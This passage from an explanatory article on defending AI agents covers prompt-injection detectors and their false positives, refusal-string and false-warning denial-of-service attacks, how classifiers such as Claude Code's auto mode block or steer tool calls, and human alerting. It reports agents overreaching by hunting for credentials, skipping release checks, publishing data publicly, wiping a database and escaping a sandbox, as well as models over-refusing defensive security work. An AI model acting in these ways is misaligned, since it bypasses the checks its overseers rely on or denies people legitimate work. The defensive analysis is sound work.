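Removal hardly reduced successful attacks on BIPIA's programming questions, because it deleted the planted instructions but left the malicious code that came with them. In another test, Das and colleagues found that 82% of cleaned texts exactly matched the originals from before the injection. In the rest, even a small difference could matter if it changed an account number, though it might not matter in a news article.

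The zeros in the table are also open to doubt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, whose own method scored one of them, consider the attacks in these benchmarks weak and call for stronger tests. Das and colleagues did invite experts to attack an email agent, giving them its source code and showing them which passages the filter removed. Attacks succeeded in 2.8% of attempts with the filter and 34.4% without it.

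### Over-defence

*Over-defence* means flagging harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks. Many injections include words such as "ignore" and "instructions", so a detector trained on injections can learn to flag text for those words alone.

*InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for this. The paper compared a collection of attacks with a collection of ordinary prompts to find words that were much more common in the attacks, then discarded those that had made the list by accident. Language models wrote harmless prompts containing one, two or three of the remaining 113 words, so every alert on these prompts is a false positive. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false-positive rate of a guard model called Granite rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. Two other models, including the paper's own, flagged none of the prompts. A detector that never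 raised an alert would also score perfectly, so NotInject is useful only alongside a test with real attacks.

Later tests use more realistic text. *CAPTURE* (2025) puts NotInject's trigger words into harmless requests in particular settings, including Python programming and the stock market. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) combines 872 harmless prompts from public sources, on security, system prompts and related topics, with 600 written for the purpose. The best detector they trained scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, the usual measure, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of the public prompts about security, and 81% of hard prompts reformatted to resemble tool output, retrieved passages or official instructions. The two higher rates are for deliberately difficult text, which would be less common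 in live traffic, but agents read a lot of tool output.

Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem. In one training run, 32% of the difficult harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher, so even a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged them. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three detectors, and no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging fewer than 10% of the public prompts. Retraining with difficult harmless examples almost eliminated false alerts on the prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the public ones. Shire and Kim didn't test whether training examples closer to the public prompts would have helped.

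The products they tested also missed attacks and flagged harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of attacks and flagged 22% of the difficult harmless prompts. PromptGuard 2 flagged 15% of those prompts but caught only 37% of attacks. A simple keyword list did worst, catching 3.5% of attacks and flagging 23% of those harmless prompts.

A security team's agent that reads attack reports is a particularly hard case, because much of what it reads quotes real attacks. Exempting the reports from blocking would give anyone who got a document into the collection an unfiltered route to the agent. Giving the reports to a model without tools is safer, since it can extract file names and network addresses from a hostile text but can't act on it. The model may still refuse to help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which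 models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

A genuine email can also quote an injection. Suppose a supplier writes to the invoice company that someone has broken into its mailbox, that its bank details haven't changed, and that the company should disregard any message like the one copied below. The copied message contains hidden instructions. A detector that flags the email has found a real injection but mistaken a warning for an attack. Rejecting the email would keep the agent from seeing a warning about a fraud it faces. The system could preserve the warning by removing only the quotation, or by asking a model without tools whether the supplier's bank details have changed. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) cautions that a detector tested only on attacks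 and ordinary text may appear to work well and still block realistic messages like this one.

### Triggering false alerts on purpose

If harmless text can set off a detector, an outsider can use it to stop legitimate work, an attack known as *denial of service*. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that an attacker with full access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, could make it reject more than 97% of a user's requests by adding a short, innocuous-looking text to them. Against GPT-4o, whose parameters the attacker could not access, the attack blocked less than 16% of requests. Two countermeasures made the attack less effective but left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

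In that work, the attacker had to tamper with the user's own requests, but the attack is easier against systems that read outside documents. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes planted documents that cause a question-answering system to refuse questions chosen by the attacker. Anthropic had published a test string that made Claude refuse to respond, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an unverified first-hand account, someone put the string on a Wikipedia talk page that a working agent read on a schedule, and every session that fetched the page ended. Finding the cause took twelve hours because the sessions stopped without an error message. By May 2026, Anthropic had changed how Claude responds to the string, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*.

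If an agent is cautious enough, an outsider may be able to stop its work with false warnings even when there is no detector to trigger. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted false compliance warnings in material for 51 tasks that agents should have completed. In 9.8% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded without the warning and failed with it. When Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, the figure rose to 86.3%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it rose from 21.6% to 64.7%, and for GPT-5.4 from 27.5% to 41.2%. Gemini completed 96% of the unaltered tasks with or without the extra instruction, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no drop in performance.

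Xiao then labelled each text with its source and told the agents to check any warning against official records or the underlying content before giving up. On 15 document tasks with the false warnings present, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% under the cautious instruction to 100%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 33% to 73%. On publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. When operators add their own warnings, "check any change of bank details against the supplier record" gives the agent a way to continue, whereas "be careful with this email" encourages it to abandon the invoice.

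False warnings can also steer an agent without stopping it. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), planted safety-related text leads agents to select the attacker's preferred option. The text contains no command, so a filter that removes instructions may leave it in place.

Attackers can also slow the detector down. Many newer detectors are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the agent has to wait for them to finish. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that planted text could make such detectors produce 13 to 63 times as much output as normal. In one multi-agent system, the delay grew up to 148-fold, and agents that shared the detector had to wait even if they had never read the planted text. A time limit ends the wait, but the software must then either allow an unchecked action or refuse a legitimate one.

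### Keeping one source from stopping everyone's work

Narrower removal reduces what an attacker gains from a false alert. If the invoice company deletes only one passage, the agent still receives the rest of the email, and other suppliers' invoices are unaffected. Narrower removal also makes weaker alerts worth acting on. If mistakenly deleting a passage cost $5 and mistakenly withholding a whole email cost $60, the threshold rule would favour deletion after the scanner's alert at step 22. The company should limit interruptions to the session in the same way, so that an alert on one sender's email doesn't end work on everyone else's.

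A rate limit on each sender keeps any one of them from tying up a detector that all the agents share, whether with a flood of emails or with emails that are slow to check. The company can cap how many of a sender's emails the detector examines in an hour and how much computing time it spends on them, and put the rest in a queue. An attacker with many addresses can get around the cap, and one who forges a supplier's address can use up that supplier's allowance. The limit should therefore apply to each sender whose identity the mail system has verified, with one shared limit for all others.

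Someone should also review repeated blocks. Zhang and colleagues recommend manual checks when many requests fail. The scanner has a false-positive rate of 1%, so if its errors are independent, about one supplier in a thousand would get three or more false alerts in 20 emails by chance. When a supplier does get that many alerts, there is probably another cause, such as a real attack, an email footer that resembles an attack, or a person who wants the supplier's invoices blocked. To find out which, the reviewer needs the software's record of the source and reason for each block. Without such a record, the work can take a long time, as it did after the Wikipedia edit, when the search took twelve hours.

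Input blocking is still not enough on its own, because attackers can defeat many detectors by adapting to them. The company has to expect that some injections will reach the agent without raising an alert, and that an agent may overreach even when it has read nothing hostile. In both cases, the next chance to prevent harm is when the agent requests an action.

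## Blocking or redirecting what the agent does

When the invoice agent asks to change a supplier's bank details at step 41, the software receives a request that names a tool, the supplier and a new account number. The old details are still in place, so the software can prevent the change by refusing the request. It can also tell the agent why it refused, or what the agent may do instead. Telling the agent more usually helps it finish legitimate work, but can also help it carry out an attacker's instructions.

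### What a tool call reveals

A tool call shows what the agent is about to do, whereas the agent may ignore a hostile email. Software can therefore compare the proposed change with the user's request before any harm occurs. This comparison works the same way whether an attacker prompted the change or the agent came up with it.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a defence that tries to stop an injected plan at the first action that would achieve the attacker's goal. It doesn't cover harm done through text alone. An injection can make an agent summarise an email wrongly or include a fraudulent link in its answer, without any tool call. If the invoice agent tells a clerk that a supplier has new bank details, the clerk may make the change that the defence would have stopped the agent from making. The defence also doesn't cover ambiguous requests. When a user says "pay the bill" and there are several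 bills, paying any of them could look authorised.

A tool call also may not show what it will do. A request to run a script may be harmless or destructive, depending on what the script contains. The checker in Claude Code's auto mode therefore examines what the agent wrote into a script earlier in the session and treats a chain of commands as one action.

### Four ways to refuse

The simplest way to block an action is to return only an error. The agent may mistake the error for a technical fault and try again, or look for another way to do the same thing.

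A refusal might include the reason, for example that the company changes a supplier's bank details only after the supplier confirms them by phone. The agent can then tell the user accurately why the invoice is still unpaid.

A refusal can also include a safe alternative, such as putting the invoice on hold and opening a query for the accounts team. If the alert is false and the supplier has changed banks, the accounts team can confirm the change. Sometimes the software can make the substitution itself, for instance by saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. It then has to tell the agent, or the agent will report that it sent the email.

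Explaining a refusal and suggesting an alternative are both forms of steering, and several tools support them. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a check can return "proceed", "guide" or "interrupt". "Guide" gives corrective feedback, and "interrupt" hands control to the application or a person. In one example, ordinary code without a model makes a customer-service agent complete the required steps before it issues a refund. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) describes a similar product for employees' computers, for which an administrator writes the reason or the alternative in advance.

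The fourth option is to reduce the agent's permissions for the rest of the session. If the agent can no longer edit supplier records, the software doesn't have to detect the next attempt to edit one. But the agent can't make legitimate edits either. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks tool calls against formally written rules, measured this effect with agents that had read-only access from the start. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The completion rate for telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, stayed at about 75%. The invoice company would do better to remove only the permission to edit bank details, so that the agent can still record invoices.

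### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 for users who would otherwise approve each of the coding agent's actions by hand or turn approvals off. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

In one layer of auto mode, a probe flags suspicious tool results by adding a warning for the agent to distrust the content and return to the user's request.

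The other layer deals with actions, many of which never reach the classifier. Auto mode immediately allows file reads and edits inside the project folder, as well as commands covered by narrow rules the user has written, such as one permitting a particular test. It suspends broader rules that would let the agent run any code, since these would exempt the most dangerous commands from the classifier. Most other actions, including the remaining shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the classifier.

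The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, it examines the same material in a second stage and reasons in writing before deciding. The second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation because only the final instruction changes.

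Anthropic chose to show the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls after trying other combinations. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Given only tool calls, it caught the most dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since supplied some extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. The classifier also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent.

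According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some rules block an action whatever the user says, and the built-in example is sending secrets or code outside the organisation. Other rules allow the action if the user asks for exactly that. For example, the agent may overwrite the shared history of a branch if the user says "force-push this branch", but not if the user only says "clean up the repo". By default, the classifier treats every destination except the working folder and the project's repositories as external, so companies have to list the other servers they trust. It ignores any list stored in the project's settings files, because anyone who could change those files could add an exception.

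An agent can also delegate work to a second agent, which then takes its instructions from the first agent instead of the user. The classifier checks the assignment before the handover, when it can still compare the assignment with the user's request. When the second agent finishes, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case something it read took control of it. If the review finds a problem, auto mode still returns the results, but with a warning.

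When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running where no user can respond, it ends the process.

Google's Chrome browser has a comparable checker for its browsing agent. The "User Alignment Critic", which Google described in December 2025, is a separate model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal. It receives information about the action but not the raw web page, for much the same reason that Anthropic withholds tool results. When it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can revise the plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user.

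### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false positives, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If one action in 1,000 is overreach, then among 100,000 actions the first stage alone would block 93 of the 100 overreaching ones and about 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would block 83 overreaching actions and about 400 harmless ones. Adding the second stage is worthwhile unless missing an overreaching action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block.

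That seems a good trade for routine coding, where a false block usually leads to one retry. It might be a bad one for changes to bank details. If a missed change cost the invoice company $5,000 on average and a false block cost $2, the ratio would be 2,500, and the company should act on the first stage's answer. The company could set the check differently for each tool.

The 17% figure represents only about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic was testing its own product on its own staff's work, and other companies' agents and habits may produce different rates.

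In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every rewording did more harm than good.

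BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a harder test of this weakness, in which researchers gave the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks that placed things it was allowed to change alongside things it wasn't. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Some of the missed actions were of kinds that auto mode never sends to the classifier, but even among the kinds it does send, the classifier missed 70%. These rates don't contradict Anthropic's, since ordinary work contains fewer such ambiguities, but they suggest that auto mode is much weaker when the user's instructions don't make clear what the agent may change.

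Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later attacked the classifier at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. Anthropic reports that the share of Apollo's artificial attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic also says auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers who approved actions by hand. The company still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

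*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article, describes an engineer at the payroll firm Gusto who switches to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Another team at Gusto found at least one denial in about 10% of the sessions it analyzed. That figure includes both correct and mistaken denials, so it measures how often auto mode intervenes but not how often it is wrong.

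### What blocking costs, and what steering saves

Cancelling suspicious actions can stop a lot of useful work. *Influence Is Not Authority* reports a test of AgentWatcher, a monitor that cancels the pending tool use whenever it raises an alert. Across 200 inputs, successful attacks fell from 16% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 60% to 28%.

A strict check can also intervene often while preventing very few attacks. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a check that used a small language model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it intervened on 78% of tool calls. On one set of office tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the check, but the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3% with it. A larger model intervened on 12% of calls, but it significantly reduced successful attacks in only one group of tasks.

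A block does less damage if the agent can recover from it. *TACT-Bench* (2026) tests agents against manipulation in conversation. One guard blocked 7.1% of the 1,541 calls it checked, and 91.7% of the sessions with a block still ended in the state the benchmark defines as safe. The guard never permanently blocked an authorised action. A stricter guard blocked 32.2% of calls. It permanently blocked an authorised action in 101 harmless sessions, and 100 of those sessions failed.

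*ToolSafe* (2026) argues for giving feedback before an action runs instead of aborting the whole task, because ordinary and injected instructions are often mixed together. *Environment Steering* (2026) applies a similar idea in the software around the agent, which checks where data came from before an action takes effect and sends back corrections. Across four benchmarks, it cut attack success rates from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. Task success rose by as much as 12.7%, possibly because the corrections also caught ordinary mistakes. These figures compare the whole system with an unprotected agent, so they don't show how much the feedback added to the blocking. The benchmarks also tend to judge safety by inputs and outputs, with little attention to what happens inside a tool.

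*LEANGUARD* did separate the two. A second model reviewed the sessions and flagged 9.7% as problematic when there was no guard, 5.6% when the guard refused calls without feedback, and 6.5% when it gave feedback. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. The reviewing model also made errors, such as objecting to 18 activations of phone roaming that the rules allowed because the customer was abroad. These results don't clearly show that explaining a refusal made the agent safer or more dangerous.

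Check Point, a security company that sells products for protecting agents, has also compared blocking with steering. The Finnish technology site ETN reports that offering the agent a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as refusing the dangerous action, and that agents completed their tasks almost as often as they did without any security check. This was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. The result is a reason to try steering, but ETN gives no numbers and doesn't describe the tasks or the attacks, so we can't use it to estimate how well steering would work at the invoice company.

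*ClawSentry* provides a counterexample. It tested responses to suspicious skill packages, the add-ons that give an agent new instructions or tools. Compared with warning the agent about a flagged package, blocking the package lowered the rate of successful attacks by 16 percentage points and the rate of completed tasks by 2.4 points. Blocking also did better than feedback on both measures, though the difference in attacks was only 2 points in a set of 60 cases, or about one case. Still, it makes sense that steering helps little when an entire package is hostile, since the agent can usually do without the package.

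Where steering works, the invoice company could use it on much weaker alerts than would justify ending the task. Suppose a refusal that ends the task costs the company $60 when the alert is false, while a refusal with a usable alternative costs $3. If both avert a $5,000 loss, the probability of harm needed to justify a refusal falls from 1.2% to 0.06% when the agent is offered an alternative. Even if steering averts only $3,000, the threshold is 0.1%.

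### An eager agent and a hijacked one

Steering suits overreach because the agent is still trying to do what the user wants. If an invoice agent has "corrected" an account number from a scanned invoice, it has no reason to keep the change once it learns that the accounts team handles such corrections.

Refusing an agent's action without offering an alternative can make overreach worse, because the agent may treat the refusal as another obstacle to get around. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Another agent failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. In a later case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. None of these agents was under attack when it tried to get past the obstacle it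 had met.

An injected agent may also look for a way past the obstacle, and the planted instructions are still in its context. If the software refuses to change the bank details, the agent might ask a clerk to change them or add the new account number to an outgoing payment. According to ETN, Check Point therefore recommends steering agents that pursue their task too hard, which it considers the much more common problem, and immediately and automatically stopping agents that an attacker controls.

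Each retry also gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If it misses 5.7% of harmful attempts, as auto mode did with the artificial data leaks, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 16%, and for 20 attempts it is 69%. The errors probably aren't independent, because a checker that recognises an attempt once is likely to recognise a similar one. But a limit on retries is still necessary. In *OSGuard* (2026), the guard gives the agent brief feedback and lets it propose another action from the same point, and the task fails if the agent uses up its attempts.

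A detailed explanation of why an action was blocked may reveal the rule. "We block payments above $10,000 to new accounts" reveals the exact limit to the agent and anyone who can read its output. "This payment needs approval, and you can request it here" is just as useful to an honest agent and reveals less. *StepGuard* (2026) goes further by replacing a blocked call with a prompt to reconsider and hiding the guard's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for the agent to correct a false alert, and false alerts are common when an agent has read something suspicious. In about a quarter of the false alerts that *StepGuard* analysed, the agent had already handled the suspicious material safely.

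The feedback can even carry the injection. If a checker quotes a hostile email when explaining a refusal, the planted instructions reach the agent again, this time in a message from the security software. *Kaer* (2026) avoids this in a system where one model plans the work and other agents carry it out. When an agent fails, the planner receives only a fixed message chosen from a list, with no text from the agent. In tests of five systems, *Kaer* was the most secure with all three models. However, its planner didn't receive useful details, such as where to find something, and with one of the models *Kaer* completed the fewest tasks. The systems that passed on every reply completed more tasks but were the least secure.

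At step 41, the company doesn't know for certain which kind of agent it has. Because the scanner raised an alert at step 22, the company should refuse the change without a detailed reason, remove the permission to edit bank details and ask a person to look at the session. Without that alert, it could reasonably refuse the change, suggest a query to the accounts team and let the agent continue. If the agent accepts that suggestion, that is mild evidence of overreach. If it tries to get the same account number into the records by another route, injection becomes more likely, although some agents are just persistent.

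### Delays and missing verdicts

To block an action before it runs, a system must hold it until the check finishes. Help Net Security's *Check Point unveils AI Defense Plane* (2026) repeats the company's claim that its protection takes less than 50 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds per check, checking all 41 steps of the invoice session would add about two seconds. A model that reasons for five seconds per check would add almost three and a half minutes.

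A two-stage check avoids most of this delay. If the first stage hypothetically takes 0.3 seconds and the second takes five, and 8.5% of actions go to the second stage (auto mode's rate on harmless actions), the average delay is about 0.7 seconds. Operators can also exempt routine commands, but even a narrow exemption may let through a dangerous variation of a permitted command. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier, which delays even commands the user had already approved.

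Sometimes a check produces no verdict. The software must then fail open, by allowing the action, or fail closed, by refusing it. Claude Code's auto mode fails closed if the classifier gives no usable answer, and tells the user that the check produced no verdict. Without that message, the user might think the classifier judged the action dangerous and abandon something harmless.

In September 2025, Microsoft announced external threat checks for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents. A company could connect its own security system, which received the agent's planned action and had one second to approve or block it. If the system didn't respond in time, the agent went ahead.

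The two defaults harm different people. When software fails open, the user notices nothing, and any loss falls on the company or on whoever owns the money or data involved. They may not learn that nobody checked the action. When it fails closed, users wait or lose work, and an outage at the security provider also stops the agent. Users complain more readily about delays than about checks they never see, so a product maker has a commercial reason to fail open even where failing closed would be better for its customers.

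Without a verdict, the company can estimate which default is cheaper only from the base rate of harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and causes an average loss of $5,000, allowing an unchecked action costs 50 cents on average. Refusing it is better if the delay costs less than that, which is likely when the check will be working again in a minute. During an outage that lasts all day, the delays could easily cost more.

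That estimate assumes that missing verdicts are unrelated to attacks. Zhou and colleagues found that planted text can make some detectors run many times longer. Suppose the check times out on one in 1,000 harmless actions and on half of the harmful ones. A timeout then has a likelihood ratio of 500, which makes it as strong a sign of harm as many alerts. It raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to 4.8%, and the average cost of allowing the action from 50 cents to $238. A checker that never reads tool results is less exposed, though planted text can still reach it if the agent copies the text into a tool call.

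The company can set different defaults for different actions. When the check is down, it can let the agent keep reading invoices but hold payments, changes to bank details and messages to outsiders in a queue until the check returns. For actions in between, it can fall back on a few fixed rules, such as allowing payments only to accounts it has paid before. The software should record every action it allowed without a verdict so that the company can review them later. It should also leave refusals caused by an outage out of the retry count, since they aren't evidence about the agent's behaviour.

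## Alerting people and waiting for their decision

The invoice company's software can also leave a decision to a person. It can alert an employee while the agent keeps working, which is known as *alert-only* operation, or it can hold an action until the employee approves or refuses it. An alert doesn't delay the agent, but the employee has to step in before the harm happens. An approval request delays the work until somebody answers, and the company depends on the answer being right.

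Suppose the scanner's alert at step 22 had gone to an employee, and each step took ten seconds. The agent would write its note to memory 80 seconds after the alert, email the supplier after 130 seconds and try to change the bank details after 190 seconds. An employee who opened the alert after five minutes would be too late to stop any of these actions.

### How much harm fits into the delay

A simple formula gives the harm that an agent can do before an alert stops it:

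exposure = (detection time + triage time + time to act) × rate of harm.

Detection time runs from the first harmful step to the alert, triage time from the alert to a decision, and time to act from the decision until the agent has stopped. If a hijacked invoice agent cost a company $10 a minute and these stages took 1, 15 and 4 minutes, the company would lose $200. Having an employee decide in five minutes instead of 15 would save $100, while instant detection would save only $10.

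The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily, but some actions do all their harm at once. Michael Vallas, a technical executive at the security firm Goldilock Secure, describes an agent at a company called PocketOS that was trying to fix what looked like a configuration or credential problem. It reportedly wiped the customer database and the backups in nine seconds. This is a second-hand account from someone who argues for hardware that physically disconnects systems, and the figure may not be exact. But few people could open an alert, understand it and act on it even in 90 seconds. Once the data is gone, a faster response saves no more of it, so a company needs to hold such actions before they run.

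Publication is also hard to undo. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to post its results only to Slack but also submitted them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several people competing on the same problem had already seen the method, and they used it in their own entries.

People have a better chance of stopping slower harms. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute discovered that a model under evaluation had used real accounts and services outside the test's boundary. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it, which doesn't include the time before detection.

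In August, OpenAI set targets for its own research. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could run for an hour after the system detects the activity.

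### The September 2026 case

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives clock times from OpenAI's incident report, and Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) gives matching intervals.

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
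|---|---|---|
| 9:50 | The agent receives its first reply from the chatbot | – |
| 10:02 | The monitor raises its highest alert | 12 |
| 10:05 | A reviewer acknowledges the alert | 3 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 149 |

About 91% of the 164 minutes passed after someone saw the alert. Under the rule OpenAI had published in August, the teams should have paused the run by about 10:32 unless they had shown the alert was false.

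OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. According to the company's report, as quoted by NDTV, this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". A likely explanation is that reviewers read alerts differently when they expect dangerous runs to stop automatically. If a run is still going, they may think the system has judged it safe or is about to stop it. An alert with the text "the automatic stop failed and the run is still active" would have ruled out both interpretations.

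The reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. An acknowledgement shows that somebody has seen an alert, but it doesn't settle who will decide what to do or by when. A company that tracked only the time to acknowledgement would have recorded a three-minute response.

The delay did little damage. The agent sent about 20 questions, the first of which asked for the capital of France. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI nevertheless paused training of its most advanced models, for the second time in less than three months. OpenAI has since introduced a central switch called Control Room that stops a job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Infobae argues that the slow part was deciding to stop the agent, in which case a faster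 switch wouldn't have helped much.

OpenAI also found mistakes in how it had assessed similar events, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The monitor had rated some events as less severe than it should have. In other cases, OpenAI assumed that an agent hadn't reached the outside world because it hadn't obtained the information it wanted, although its requests had already gone out. A reviewer at the invoice company could make the same mistake if the agent emailed confidential data to a stranger and got no reply, since the data would still have left the company.

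Sometimes people see a warning sign and decide it doesn't need a response. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report about the attack, says that an OpenAI team had seen agents communicating through a message board several times, including in late May. The team decided not to interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior. A rule about which observations staff must report might have changed that decision, but a faster alert wouldn't have.

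### Pausing only after an alert

A company can also let an agent run without approvals and make it wait only when something looks wrong. OpenAI built a monitor to do this after the GitHub post and the model's other actions led the company to pause internal access to the model. The monitor reviews the whole session as it develops, not just single actions. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user inspects the session and can let the model continue if the alert was false.

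This reduces the number of questions people have to answer, and a false alert only pauses the model until the user responds. But detection takes time, so the model may do something harmful before it is paused.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity, but it gives no numbers. In one miss, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. Rating this miss as low severity may make the monitor look better than it was, because the harm was avoided by luck. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

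Outside developers get a less flexible system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, part of its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. Whether it can stop a conversation depends on how the developer's software connects to OpenAI. Some connections allow automatic stopping, some produce only alerts, and the system doesn't monitor one older type. Signing up for alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping. Developers could easily miss this, which could lead to the same confusion as in September.

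The alert can also mislead developers, because a field showing that OpenAI has registered a block on the conversation doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The block also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. OpenAI tells developers to check their own records of tool calls and to stop sending further actions from the conversation. Developers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alert is more disruptive for them than for users of OpenAI's internal monitor.

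### How often people catch a dangerous command

Holding an action for approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also checked how many of the same commands auto mode blocked.

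The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed allow a fuller comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to only 943, because they refused just six of the 116 that auto mode allowed.

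The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The testers also had no code of their own to protect and were presumably keen to finish the job. A developer working on a live database might read more carefully. But dangerous commands are probably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, and many are less obvious, which makes them easier to miss. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side in this test, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Its earlier false-positive rate of 0.4% for auto mode comes from different traffic. Anthropic also published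 the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

Anthropic also studied real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. Some of the gap may come from differences in the kind of work. If other developers switch to manual approval for risky work, as the engineer at Gusto does for live infrastructure, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm.

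For the invoice email, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would be worse than no reviewer. If the reviewer misses 86% of attacks and rejects 3% of harmless emails, asking about the scanner's alert costs an average of about $52 under the earlier figures, compared with $47 for letting the email through. An employee who gets one email and a specific question about it should do better than a tester working through dozens of requests, but the company would have to measure that.

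### What approval rates show

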